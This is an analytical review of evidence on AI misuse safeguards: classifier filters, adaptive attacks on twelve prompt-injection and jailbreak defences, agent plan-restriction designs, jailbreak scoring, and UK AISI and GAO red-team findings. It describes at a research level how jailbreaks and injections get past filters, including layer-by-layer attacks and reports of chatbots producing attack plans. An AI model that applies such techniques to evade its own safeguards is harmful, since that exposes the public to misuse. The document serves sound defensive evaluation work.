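A jailbreak counts as high-risk here if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours. Nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions.

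The evidence for a large cost saving is convincing. If the old filters added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 paper, the new ones add less than 1%. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 paper's 0.38%, but in their own comparison the older type of filter refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

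The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. At the old filters' rate of 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, red teamers would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 queries. If discoveries are random and independent, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system is probably stronger than the old filters, but a single discovery is too little evidence to show that it is stronger than the two-stage filter. The bounty rules and the questions also changed between some of the tests.

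Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Automated attacks have since got past filters in production.

### Why most alarms are false

Hardly any users want to build a weapon, which makes a filter's alarms much less reliable than its error rates suggest. Suppose a service gets a million harmless requests and ten harmful ones, and the filter catches nine of the ten. The share of alarms that are correct is

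9 / (9 + f × 1,000,000),

where f is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter flags.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 440,000 | 9 | 0.002% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 9 | 0.24% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

The first three rates are the refusal figures for Anthropic's prototype, its improved chemical-weapons filters and the 2026 system. They only approximate the false-positive rates, because a few of the refusals may have been justified. Even at 0.05%, about 98% of the alarms are false. Catching all ten harmful requests would raise the share of correct alarms only to 2%. To make about half the alarms correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to around one in 100,000.

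How much the false alarms matter depends on what the service does next. If it only withholds one answer, 500 disappointed users in a million requests may be acceptable. If it suspended accounts or called the police on a single alarm, the person affected would nearly always be innocent. A two-stage filter works so well because an alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check. At a rate of 5.5%, the probe would pass on about 55,000 of the million harmless requests. Refusing that many would be intolerable, but checking them again takes only some extra computing.

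Waiting for several alarms from one account before acting also helps. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a user who sends 100 harmless requests has about a 5% chance of setting off at least one alarm, but about a 1 in 50,000 chance of setting off three. This assumes that false alarms are independent, which they won't be for a chemistry student whose questions all resemble the restricted subjects.

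### Jailbreaks against complete systems

Many jailbreak studies attack a model without filters, and their success rates can make a commercial service look less safe than it is. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried ten published jailbreak methods on seven models, then checked whether six filters would have caught the prompts or the answers. They used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic.

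Nearly every attack method was detectable by at least one filter. Against Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, a method called TAP succeeded 98% of the time without a filter. OpenAI's moderation filter missed 28% of the TAP attempts, Meta's LlamaGuard missed 8%, and OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model used as a filter, missed 1%. A method that hides the request in a programming task evaded the filters more often. It succeeded 71% of the time against an unfiltered GPT-4o, and the same three filters missed 41%, 13% and 2% of the attempts. Some of those missed attempts wouldn't have produced a harmful answer anyway.

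"At least one filter" is a generous standard, though. A service has to choose its filters before it knows which attack is coming, and if it runs all of them, it also gets all their false alarms. One of the six, PromptGuard, stopped almost everything but also flagged every harmless request. On plain requests without a jailbreak, LlamaGuard caught 96% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. For o3, the figures were 99% and 14%, and checking a conversation took about seven seconds and cost about a cent. The harmless requests were deliberately difficult, such as one for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, so these false-positive rates would be lower in everyday traffic.

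Most of the ten methods also predate any serious attempt to beat filters. Their inventors designed them to overcome a model's refusals, and the prompts often look strange enough for a filter to detect. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that most of the attacks weren't designed to evade filters and that their budget ruled out large numbers of attempts. Their study is good evidence that a high success rate against an unfiltered model doesn't carry over to a filtered service. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who can see the filter's refusals and adapt.

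### The US government's covert tests

Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, acted as such attackers in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes their covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two of the services produced information for building and detonating a bomb to cause mass casualties. The other two produced information for attacking the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each test took less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted every time, by refusing, removing text or suspending an account, but the investigators always got round them with common techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

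The services resisted at first. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the report, recounts that the investigators, who posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI, began with prewritten prompts from standards bodies and academic studies. These failed on all four services, and the investigators succeeded only when they improvised in response to the answers. The opening of the Associated Press story, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), says only that the four services created proposals for an attack "when prompted by investigators", which could easily lead readers to conclude that asking was enough.

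A filter can also apply its rules correctly to nearly every answer and still let a plan through. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three (less than 1%) fell short of its current policy. Yet GAO considered the information from the whole exchange sufficient for an attack. Perhaps those three answers contained most of the important information, or perhaps the investigators assembled the plan from answers that were each acceptable. A filter with a lower threshold for blocking might help in the first case. In the second, the developer would need to judge the purpose of a whole conversation, which is harder.

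These results can't be turned into a failure rate for filters. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators tested each service once and didn't disclose which one produced which plan. With four successes in four independent tests, the true success rate could be as low as about 47% at 95% confidence. The tests covered refusal training and account monitoring as well as filters. The published tests of Constitutional Classifiers concern CBRN weapons, so a plan involving ordinary explosives or firearms doesn't contradict them, but it does show how much harm lies outside the subjects that the best-tested filters cover.

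How much the chatbots added is also uncertain. The online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the information wasn't new and says the danger was getting plans in hours rather than weeks or months. All four companies told GAO they had improved their safeguards since the tests. Nobody can know whether the same approach would still work until someone repeats the tests.

Anthropic isn't satisfied with its own filters. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. A company loses money by holding back a product, so the pause is more persuasive than a favourable sentence in a system card would be. The pause also fits the requirement that a safeguard keep working for more capable models, because one missed answer can do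 more damage when the model knows more.

### Grades for three kinds of use

Filters are established as a protection against accidental harm when the content is obviously harmful. Such accidents involve no attempt at disguise, and the independent test by Xin and colleagues found that an inexpensive filter catches 96% of undisguised harmful requests, with a known rate of false alarms. The filter should do about as well when a model drifts into such content unasked, though Xin and colleagues didn't test this directly. The grade doesn't cover subtler accidents, such as plausible but dangerous medical advice, which these filters aren't built to recognise.

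Filters get two grades against casual misuse, depending on the harm. For CBRN weapons, a filter like Anthropic's is established against a person who asks a few times and gives up, since hundreds of motivated people needed thousands of hours to get through. That grade would no longer hold if a working jailbreak became public, because casual users could copy it. For planning violence, the grade is only partial. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports an investigation that the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published in March 2026. Testers posing as 13-year-olds got help with planning violent attacks from eight of ten popular chatbots, and Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every exchange. Those chatbots may have had weak filters or none for this purpose, but the distinction would matter little to a parent.

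Filters only partly stop determined attackers. Skilled people have found universal jailbreaks for more than one version of Anthropic's filters. GAO's investigators needed less than two working days per service to succeed, and their report mentions no special tools. Filters do make attacks slower and more expensive, and the 2026 leaderboard that prices attacks on four models is an attempt to measure by how much.

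## Twelve published defences tested again by stronger attackers

Most published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have not been tested as heavily as Anthropic's filters, which people attacked for thousands of hours. Their low attack success rates often come from tests against a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of these defences against attackers who could adapt. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and universities. Most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks raised the rate to 90% or more for ten of them.

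### Four families of defence

Prompting defences change the text the model receives. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from outside data, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside data so that the model still follows it. RPO adds automatically optimised wording meant to block jailbreaks.

In the second family, developers train the model on examples of attacks, hoping it will learn to resist new ones. The third family consists of filters, mostly small classifiers that detect injected instructions. The fourth relies on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text probably contains instructions that interfered with the task. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, harmless request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for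 that action presumably came from the outside data.

| Family | Defence | Threat | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Prompt injection | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
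| Filter | Protect AI | Prompt injection | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Prompt injection | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Prompt injection | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Secret | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Over 80% |
| Secret | MELON | Prompt injection | 95% |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model. MELON's figure comes from a test with Llama 3.3 and an attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked; without that knowledge, the attack success rate was 76%. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence on its original benchmark, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences.

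The original claim was a success rate "above 90% for most" of the twelve defences, but two later papers overstate it slightly. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, gives a rate above 90% against all twelve, as does the abstract of *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

### The attackers

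In every attack, the attacker proposes an input, sees how the system reacts, then changes the most promising attempts and tries again. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways.

In automated search, a language model rewrites earlier attempts and a second model scores the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries in each case. In reinforcement learning, the attacking model gets five rounds to improve an attack, and training then adjusts its parameters to favour attacks that scored well. Gradient methods calculate how changes in the attack text would affect the protected model's output, which requires access to the model's internals. The team used them only against RPO, where they succeeded 96% of the time, slightly less often than reinforcement learning.

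The fourth attacker was a crowd of more than 500 people, who entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and together beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both the crowd and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the crowd in all of them. This comparison favours the crowd, because one success by anyone counted. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

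Most of the contest entries failed. Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded against Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. The Gemini result gives little sign that Spotlighting protects the model, but it doesn't show that Spotlighting makes the model easier to attack, because participants may have put more effort into one version than the other.

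### What a 1% success rate measured

The two prompting defences against injection show the sharpest contrast in the study. Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Both figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated emails, messages and bookings. Its standard attack is a fixed template that anyone can download. The table gives success rates for this template, then for the automated search.

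| Protected model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

The template's 1% success rate was measured with Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, the template succeeded against that model 5% of the time. There were 80 test cases, so the difference is about four successes versus one. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the template's success rate only from 30% to 28%. The 1% is therefore mostly due to the model's training, which gave almost no protection once the attack changed.

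The template never works on GPT-5 Mini, so any defence added to this model will score a perfect 0%, even one that does nothing.

More generally, a static test can understate a defence's vulnerability because it measures the success rate of one published attack, whereas a determined opponent will use the most successful attack they can find. That attack's success rate is at least as high as the static rate, so a static rate of 1% establishes only that the real vulnerability is at least 1%. The adaptive rate of 99% is also a lower bound, but the real vulnerability can be at most one percentage point higher.

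The same reasoning applies to the most encouraging number in the table, the 47% for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break this combination too, but they didn't demonstrate it, and the drop from 75% may be a real benefit.

### The same mistake with image classifiers

Researchers had made this mistake before, with programs that recognise images. Slightly changing a picture can often make such a program mislabel it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, the calculation an attacker uses to find which small changes to a picture would most mislead the program. Standard attacks failed because they needed the gradient, but pictures that could fool the program still existed, and the three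 researchers found them using new techniques.

Two years later, most researchers knew they should test defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past thirteen defences from top conferences (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020), even though the inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen. A report of adaptive testing is therefore weak evidence by itself that a defence works, since its inventors may not find the attack that beats it.

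Nicholas Carlini worked on both of these studies and on the one from 2025, so he could repeat their lesson to language-model researchers. Nasr and colleagues offer a technical explanation for why those researchers didn't apply it. Against images, a standard algorithm that anybody could run was a strong attack and needed little compute. Text is harder to attack automatically because a word can't change by a tiny amount as the colour of a pixel can. One well-known gradient method takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens. Without a strong attack that needed little compute, researchers reused lists of old jailbreaks or ran general-purpose attacks with little compute.

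That explains why good tests were rare, but probably not why so many people trusted the poor ones. A fixed benchmark gives every paper a comparable number, and a weak attack makes that number look good. The field also had a warning earlier in 2025, when a study by Zhan and colleagues got past eight defences against prompt injection more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching*.

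### Cheap attackers and layered defences

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They say they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. This is normal in computer security, but a company that mainly faces opportunists also needs to know how hard each defence is to break.

The attacks needed few queries in the AgentDojo tests, with a median of between 13 and 110 before the first success, depending on the defence and the model. However, the search used the system's response to each attempt and, when attacking a filter, the filter's confidence score. A real attacker might not have this information. For example, someone who plants instructions on a web page may never learn why they failed.

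*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a more limited attacker. This attacker doesn't know which defence is in place or what the user will ask for, learns only how often an injection succeeds, and has six rounds to revise it. On GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 28.0% of the time against PIGuard, which had stopped the static template completely. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded against PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. So a filter that fails against a strong attacker can still stop many weaker attacks. But with PIGuard in place, agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by a quarter to a half.

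The attacker's success also depended on the user's request. It beat PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini 17.3% of the time when users specified everything themselves, and 54.2% of the time when they told the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as an online to-do list. An injection in a to-do list can look like another item, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands may miss it.

Testing each defence alone is a more serious limitation, because real services combine them, as Anthropic does with its input and output filters. Nasr and colleagues write that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the problem, but they give no separate figures for stacks of detectors. They did test some pairs of defences, by adding seven of the others to both ordinary Llama 3.3 and MetaSecAlign. Using MetaSecAlign instead of ordinary Llama 3.3 never lowered the search's success rate by more than 11 percentage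 points. But in the cases where the search succeeded, the median number of queries at least doubled for every pair, and with MELON it rose from 13 to 77. In this small sample, a second layer slowed attacks but didn't prevent many of them.

Layering defences can help more against a weaker attacker. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker to try to extract secrets from a model's instructions. Each of the five defences that relied on a model failed badly on its own after 39 to 277 rounds of ten attacks. When the researchers combined all five, 5,000 attacks produced 23 minor leaks, and none revealed a secret word for word.

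The researchers recommend a simpler safeguard, a fixed rule outside the model that blocks any reply containing text from the secret instructions. They recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but they counted leaks by searching for the same kind of exact text that the rule blocks. A reply containing the secret in disguised form could therefore have passed the rule without being counted. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such safeguards.

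Layered safeguards multiply an attacker's work only if the attacker must beat them all at once. Suppose three layers each independently stop 90% of attempts. An attacker who must beat all three at once will succeed about once in 1,000 tries. An attacker who can solve each layer separately and combine the solutions needs an average of ten tries per layer, or 30 in all. *STACK* (2025) introduced attacks of the second kind, which break a chain of safeguards one component at a time. One precaution is to avoid revealing which component blocked a request.

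### Limiting what an agent can do

Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside data. In most of the study's scenarios, the injected text would arrive too late to change such a plan, so the attack would certainly fail. Five of the study's fourteen authors helped create CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps and tools needed. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted material and can extract a date or a name, but it cannot change the program. Ordinary software runs the steps, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against a policy before any consequential action. If the user asks for a summary of today's emails, the program has no step for sending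 money, so an email that demands a payment does not cause one.

Narisetty and colleagues compare this with an older problem in databases, where attackers typed commands into forms meant for data. Developers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each database query before inserting the user's input, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious input. They can't apply the same solution directly to language models because English has no grammar that separates commands from information, so the separation has to happen outside the model.

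In its designers' own tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No injection of the kind it is meant to stop succeeded. The designers also demonstrated two indirect ways for private data to leak. CaMeL doesn't try to stop injections that only make a summary misleading, because they involve no forbidden action.

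The adaptive tests so far are encouraging but small. Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of permissions. Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to fool it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The custom attack did worse than the standard one, so it was probably a poor attack. The test also used a small open-weight model, and the researchers work for LaunchSafe, a start-up that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. Ma and colleagues' stronger attacker succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% without a defence. They found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of their five models.

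This loss of usefulness may be the bigger obstacle. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something, so the benchmark favours designs that never change the plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in which the agent has to replan and follow some helpful instructions from outside, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Almost all of the ten defences it tested were either too insecure or too restrictive for real use. CaMeL and Progent lost much of their usefulness, and PIGuard's fell almost to zero.

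*INFUSE* (2026) tested simplified controls modelled on CaMeL and Progent and found no clear reduction in attacks, so borrowing the idea isn't enough to get the protection. This is only weak evidence about the full systems. Limiting an agent's actions is a partial safeguard that works well when the user's request settles what the agent should do, but no large, independent team has yet attacked it as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked the other defences. Prompt injection is still unsolved for agents that must decide what to do from what they read.

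### Jailbreaks that only looked successful

Weak attacks make defences look better than they are, and careless scoring can do the same for attacks. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time, but GPT-4's answers were mostly empty or incoherent. Many studies had counted any answer that wasn't an explicit refusal as a successful attack.

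Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 harmful requests and a language model that judges the answers. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the two ratings for quality run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does useless nonsense. Souly and colleagues compared this and several older scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Simply searching for phrases of refusal overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT was off by 0.01. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search even tended to rank jailbreaks in the opposite order from people.

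Souly and colleagues then tested 37 jailbreaks, and most scored well below their inventors' claims. One reason is that a jailbreak can make the model less capable. They showed this with a model that had no safety training and so had no refusals to overcome. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make this model's answers worse. The same jailbreaks also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

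An attacker who picked the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would still have achieved an average score between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model, so these results don't show that the models were safe. Those averages are probably somewhat too high, because choosing the best of 37 scores favours those that the judge mistakenly set too high.

This criticism hardly affects the retest of the twelve defences. In AgentDojo, an attack succeeds when the agent carries out the attacker's task, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. For the two jailbreak defences, Nasr and colleagues used the HarmBench benchmark, whose automatic judge had almost no bias in Souly and colleagues' comparison. They also checked the attacks by hand, after one of their attacking models learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase.

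Poor scoring was still a problem in 2026. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested translation into rarely used languages on three small open-weight models. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by phrase search, but only 2.7% when scored by StrongREJECT's criteria. They reviewed 50 answers from one model, and 31 had only translated the request back into English. Stricter scoring doesn't remove every worry. When they sent Llama 2 plain requests with no jailbreak, 100 times each, half of the requests got at least one answer that counted as harmful by the same criteria.

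Later work confirmed that jailbreaks reduce a model's abilities, but the effect is shrinking. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found widespread losses by training models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and then jailbreaking them. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks at Anthropic, most of them from experienced red teamers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. An automated attack that evaded Anthropic's production filters on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and they averaged 40% in a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried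 out as an agent. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on these losses when arguing that a model is safe.

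## The UK finding that safeguards take forty times longer to break

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested advanced models since November 2023, has found evidence that some safeguards are getting harder to break, although its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they attacked. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that an expert needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Seven hours is 42 times as long as ten minutes, and AISI rounds the ratio to 40.

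### Two models and one kind of misuse

The forty-fold figure compares only two models, which AISI calls Model A and Model B. AISI describes both as leading systems but doesn't name their developers or say whether they share one. It measured how long an expert red-teamer took to find an attack that made each model comply with most of the requests it should refuse. These requests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

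For Model A, the tester found and used a vulnerability that was already public, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. Public vulnerabilities were not enough for Model B, so the tester had to develop a new and more complex attack, which succeeded 89% of the time.

AISI defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests to a given model. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, adds in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the attack must help someone through a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold. Anthropic's first bug bounty required answers to all ten of its questions, so an attack could be universal by AISI's definition but not meet Anthropic's standard.

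AISI found that its jailbreaks generally extract information almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. But it warns that the compliance rates for Models A and B don't measure whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

The comparison has only one time for each model, so some of the difference could be luck. Suppose both models were equally hard to break, and a tester was as likely to find an attack in any one minute as in any other. The chance that either search takes at least r times as long as the other is then 2/(1 + r), or about 5% for r = 42. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, and even less likely if the tester began by trying known attacks on Model B, as an expert presumably would.

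Selection is a bigger concern. AISI presents the pair as an example of progress in certain systems, and examples chosen to illustrate progress tend to show more of it than the average pair would.

### How the comparison became a trend

AISI kept most of the qualifications in its own summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It wrote that the time experts needed to break safeguards was increasing "for certain models and categories of harmful requests", said the comparison was between two models on biological misuse, and added that the progress "is not universal".

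The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that the time needed to break safeguards had risen from minutes to several hours "between model generations". It called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" and an example of "huge strides", without giving the number of models or the subject of the requests. It did state that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied across companies. But "model generations" suggests successive versions of a product, or progress across the whole industry, and AISI's comparison establishes neither.

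News outlets worked from this wording. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* repeated it almost unchanged. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) described a rise from minutes "in previous tests", although there had been only one earlier test. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* described the increase as taking place "across multiple model generations", which presented a comparison of two models as a trend.

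Other outlets emphasized the opposite, as in BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, although that article mentions that some newer safeguards took far more time to defeat. AISI's results don't really support that headline either, because the time needed to break a safeguard and scores on capability tests have no common scale, so their rates of progress can't be compared.

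### Hours of expert work as a measure

Expert time shows a difference between Models A and B that barely appears in the final attacks' success rates of 98% and 89%. An attacker could break Model A with published material but had to invent something to break Model B. The test is also adaptive, because the expert keeps changing the attack until it works. For a real attacker, more hours usually mean more suspicious requests, which give the developer more chances to notice and suspend the account.

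The hours depend on the attacker as well as the defence, most obviously on the attacker's skill. Davies calls them a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, which is plausible but hasn't been measured.

The time needed to break a safeguard also depends on the attackers' tools. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts try to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. If the measured time includes building such an algorithm, the first attack will appear much slower than later ones that reuse it.

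Prior knowledge probably has the largest effect on the forty-fold figure. The ten minutes for Model A don't include the time someone had already spent finding the public vulnerability. If AISI's expert had started from nothing, the ratio would have been smaller. If someone published the attack on Model B, the next attacker might need only minutes instead of seven hours.

The attackers' progress has the opposite effect on the ratio. Davies says that whenever defenders improve, the red team develops more sophisticated attacks. If the experts had gained several months of experience before they tested Model B, the ratio understates how much stronger its defences were.

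Automation weakens the measure further. In February 2026 AISI announced a fully automated method for creating universal jailbreaks, in which the only feedback required is whether the system blocks each input. AISI believes it is the first automated attack to beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which had held up well against thousands of hours of human effort. Human hours are a poor measure of the cost of an attack that a program can run alone. A price in dollars, as in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), can include the machine's time.

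The time or money needed to find a jailbreak doesn't measure how much damage it allows. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic found no common standard for measuring that damage and proposed a five-level scale for cyber jailbreaks. The scale takes into account how much capability an attacker gains and the range of tasks the jailbreak covers.

### Large gaps between systems

AISI used expert time for three further comparisons, each with a closed model that took about five hours to break. A closed model is one whose parameters the developer keeps private.

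| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two providers' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Two kinds of misuse, same model | 10 minutes (non-biological) | 5 hours (biological) | 30 |
| Two kinds of access | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (closed) | 15 |

These gaps make the forty-fold figure harder to interpret. Two recent models from different providers differed tenfold on the same kind of request. If Models A and B also came from different companies, part of the forty-fold difference may reflect one company taking more care rather than six months of progress.

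The thirty-fold gap within a single model arises because a developer can add a separate filter for biological misuse that doesn't cover other subjects. AISI also points out that a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to defend, because blocking it inconveniences fewer people. Coverage was uneven even within one subject, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Davies adds that this unevenness explains why a model can look robust in its system card and then produce toxic output for people on Twitter soon after release.

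Open-weight models are weak for a different reason. Users can remove their safeguards, and the developer can't fix a copy that someone has already downloaded.

There is therefore good evidence that safeguards against biological misuse are improving in some closed models. AISI saw much less progress on other kinds of misuse, in open-weight models, and at some companies.

### Does a more capable model resist attacks better?

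AISI found only a weak correlation between how capable models are and how well they resist attacks. It used data from a public contest in attacking AI agents, which it ran with Gray Swan, and compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted a selection of the contest's attacks. GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Some researchers had hoped that smarter models would be harder to jailbreak because they would understand when someone was manipulating them.

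R² measures how much better a straight line through the data predicts robustness than a simple guess of the average would:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors from the line) / (sum of squared errors from the average).

An R² of 1 would mean that the line predicted robustness perfectly from capability, and 0 that it didn't improve the prediction at all. At 0.097, differences in GPQA score account for just under 10% of the variance in robustness, and the typical prediction error shrinks by only about 5%, because √(1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.95. The correlation has a magnitude of √0.097, or about 0.31. R² doesn't show its direction, but Davies described the trend as positive, with more capable models slightly more robust.

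Even that slight trend may not come from capability. Companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safeguards, and a small sample can produce a weak correlation by chance. For example, if capability and safeguard strength were unrelated, a sample of 20 models would still show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, nearly one time in five.

AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and money companies put into them. The differences between providers and between subjects fit this conclusion, but the low R² doesn't prove it, because the other 90% of the variance also includes measurement error and differences in design. The contest tested attacks on agents, so its results may not apply to biological jailbreaks. They are still a good reason not to assume that the next model will be safer merely because it is more capable.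 AISI notes that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that its filter doesn't.

### Tests in 2026

AISI planned regular editions of its report but had not listed a second among its publications by late October 2026. It also keeps much of its research private, according to The New York Times, so the evidence on newer models comes largely from developers.

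In the system card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version because the one OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

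The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the jailbreak took "just six hours". Four months earlier, the British government had presented several hours as huge progress. Six hours is 36 times the ten minutes that AISI needed for non-biological misuse of one earlier model, and a little less than the time for Model B. Either comparison could mislead, because the models, the kinds of harm and probably the attackers' tools were different.

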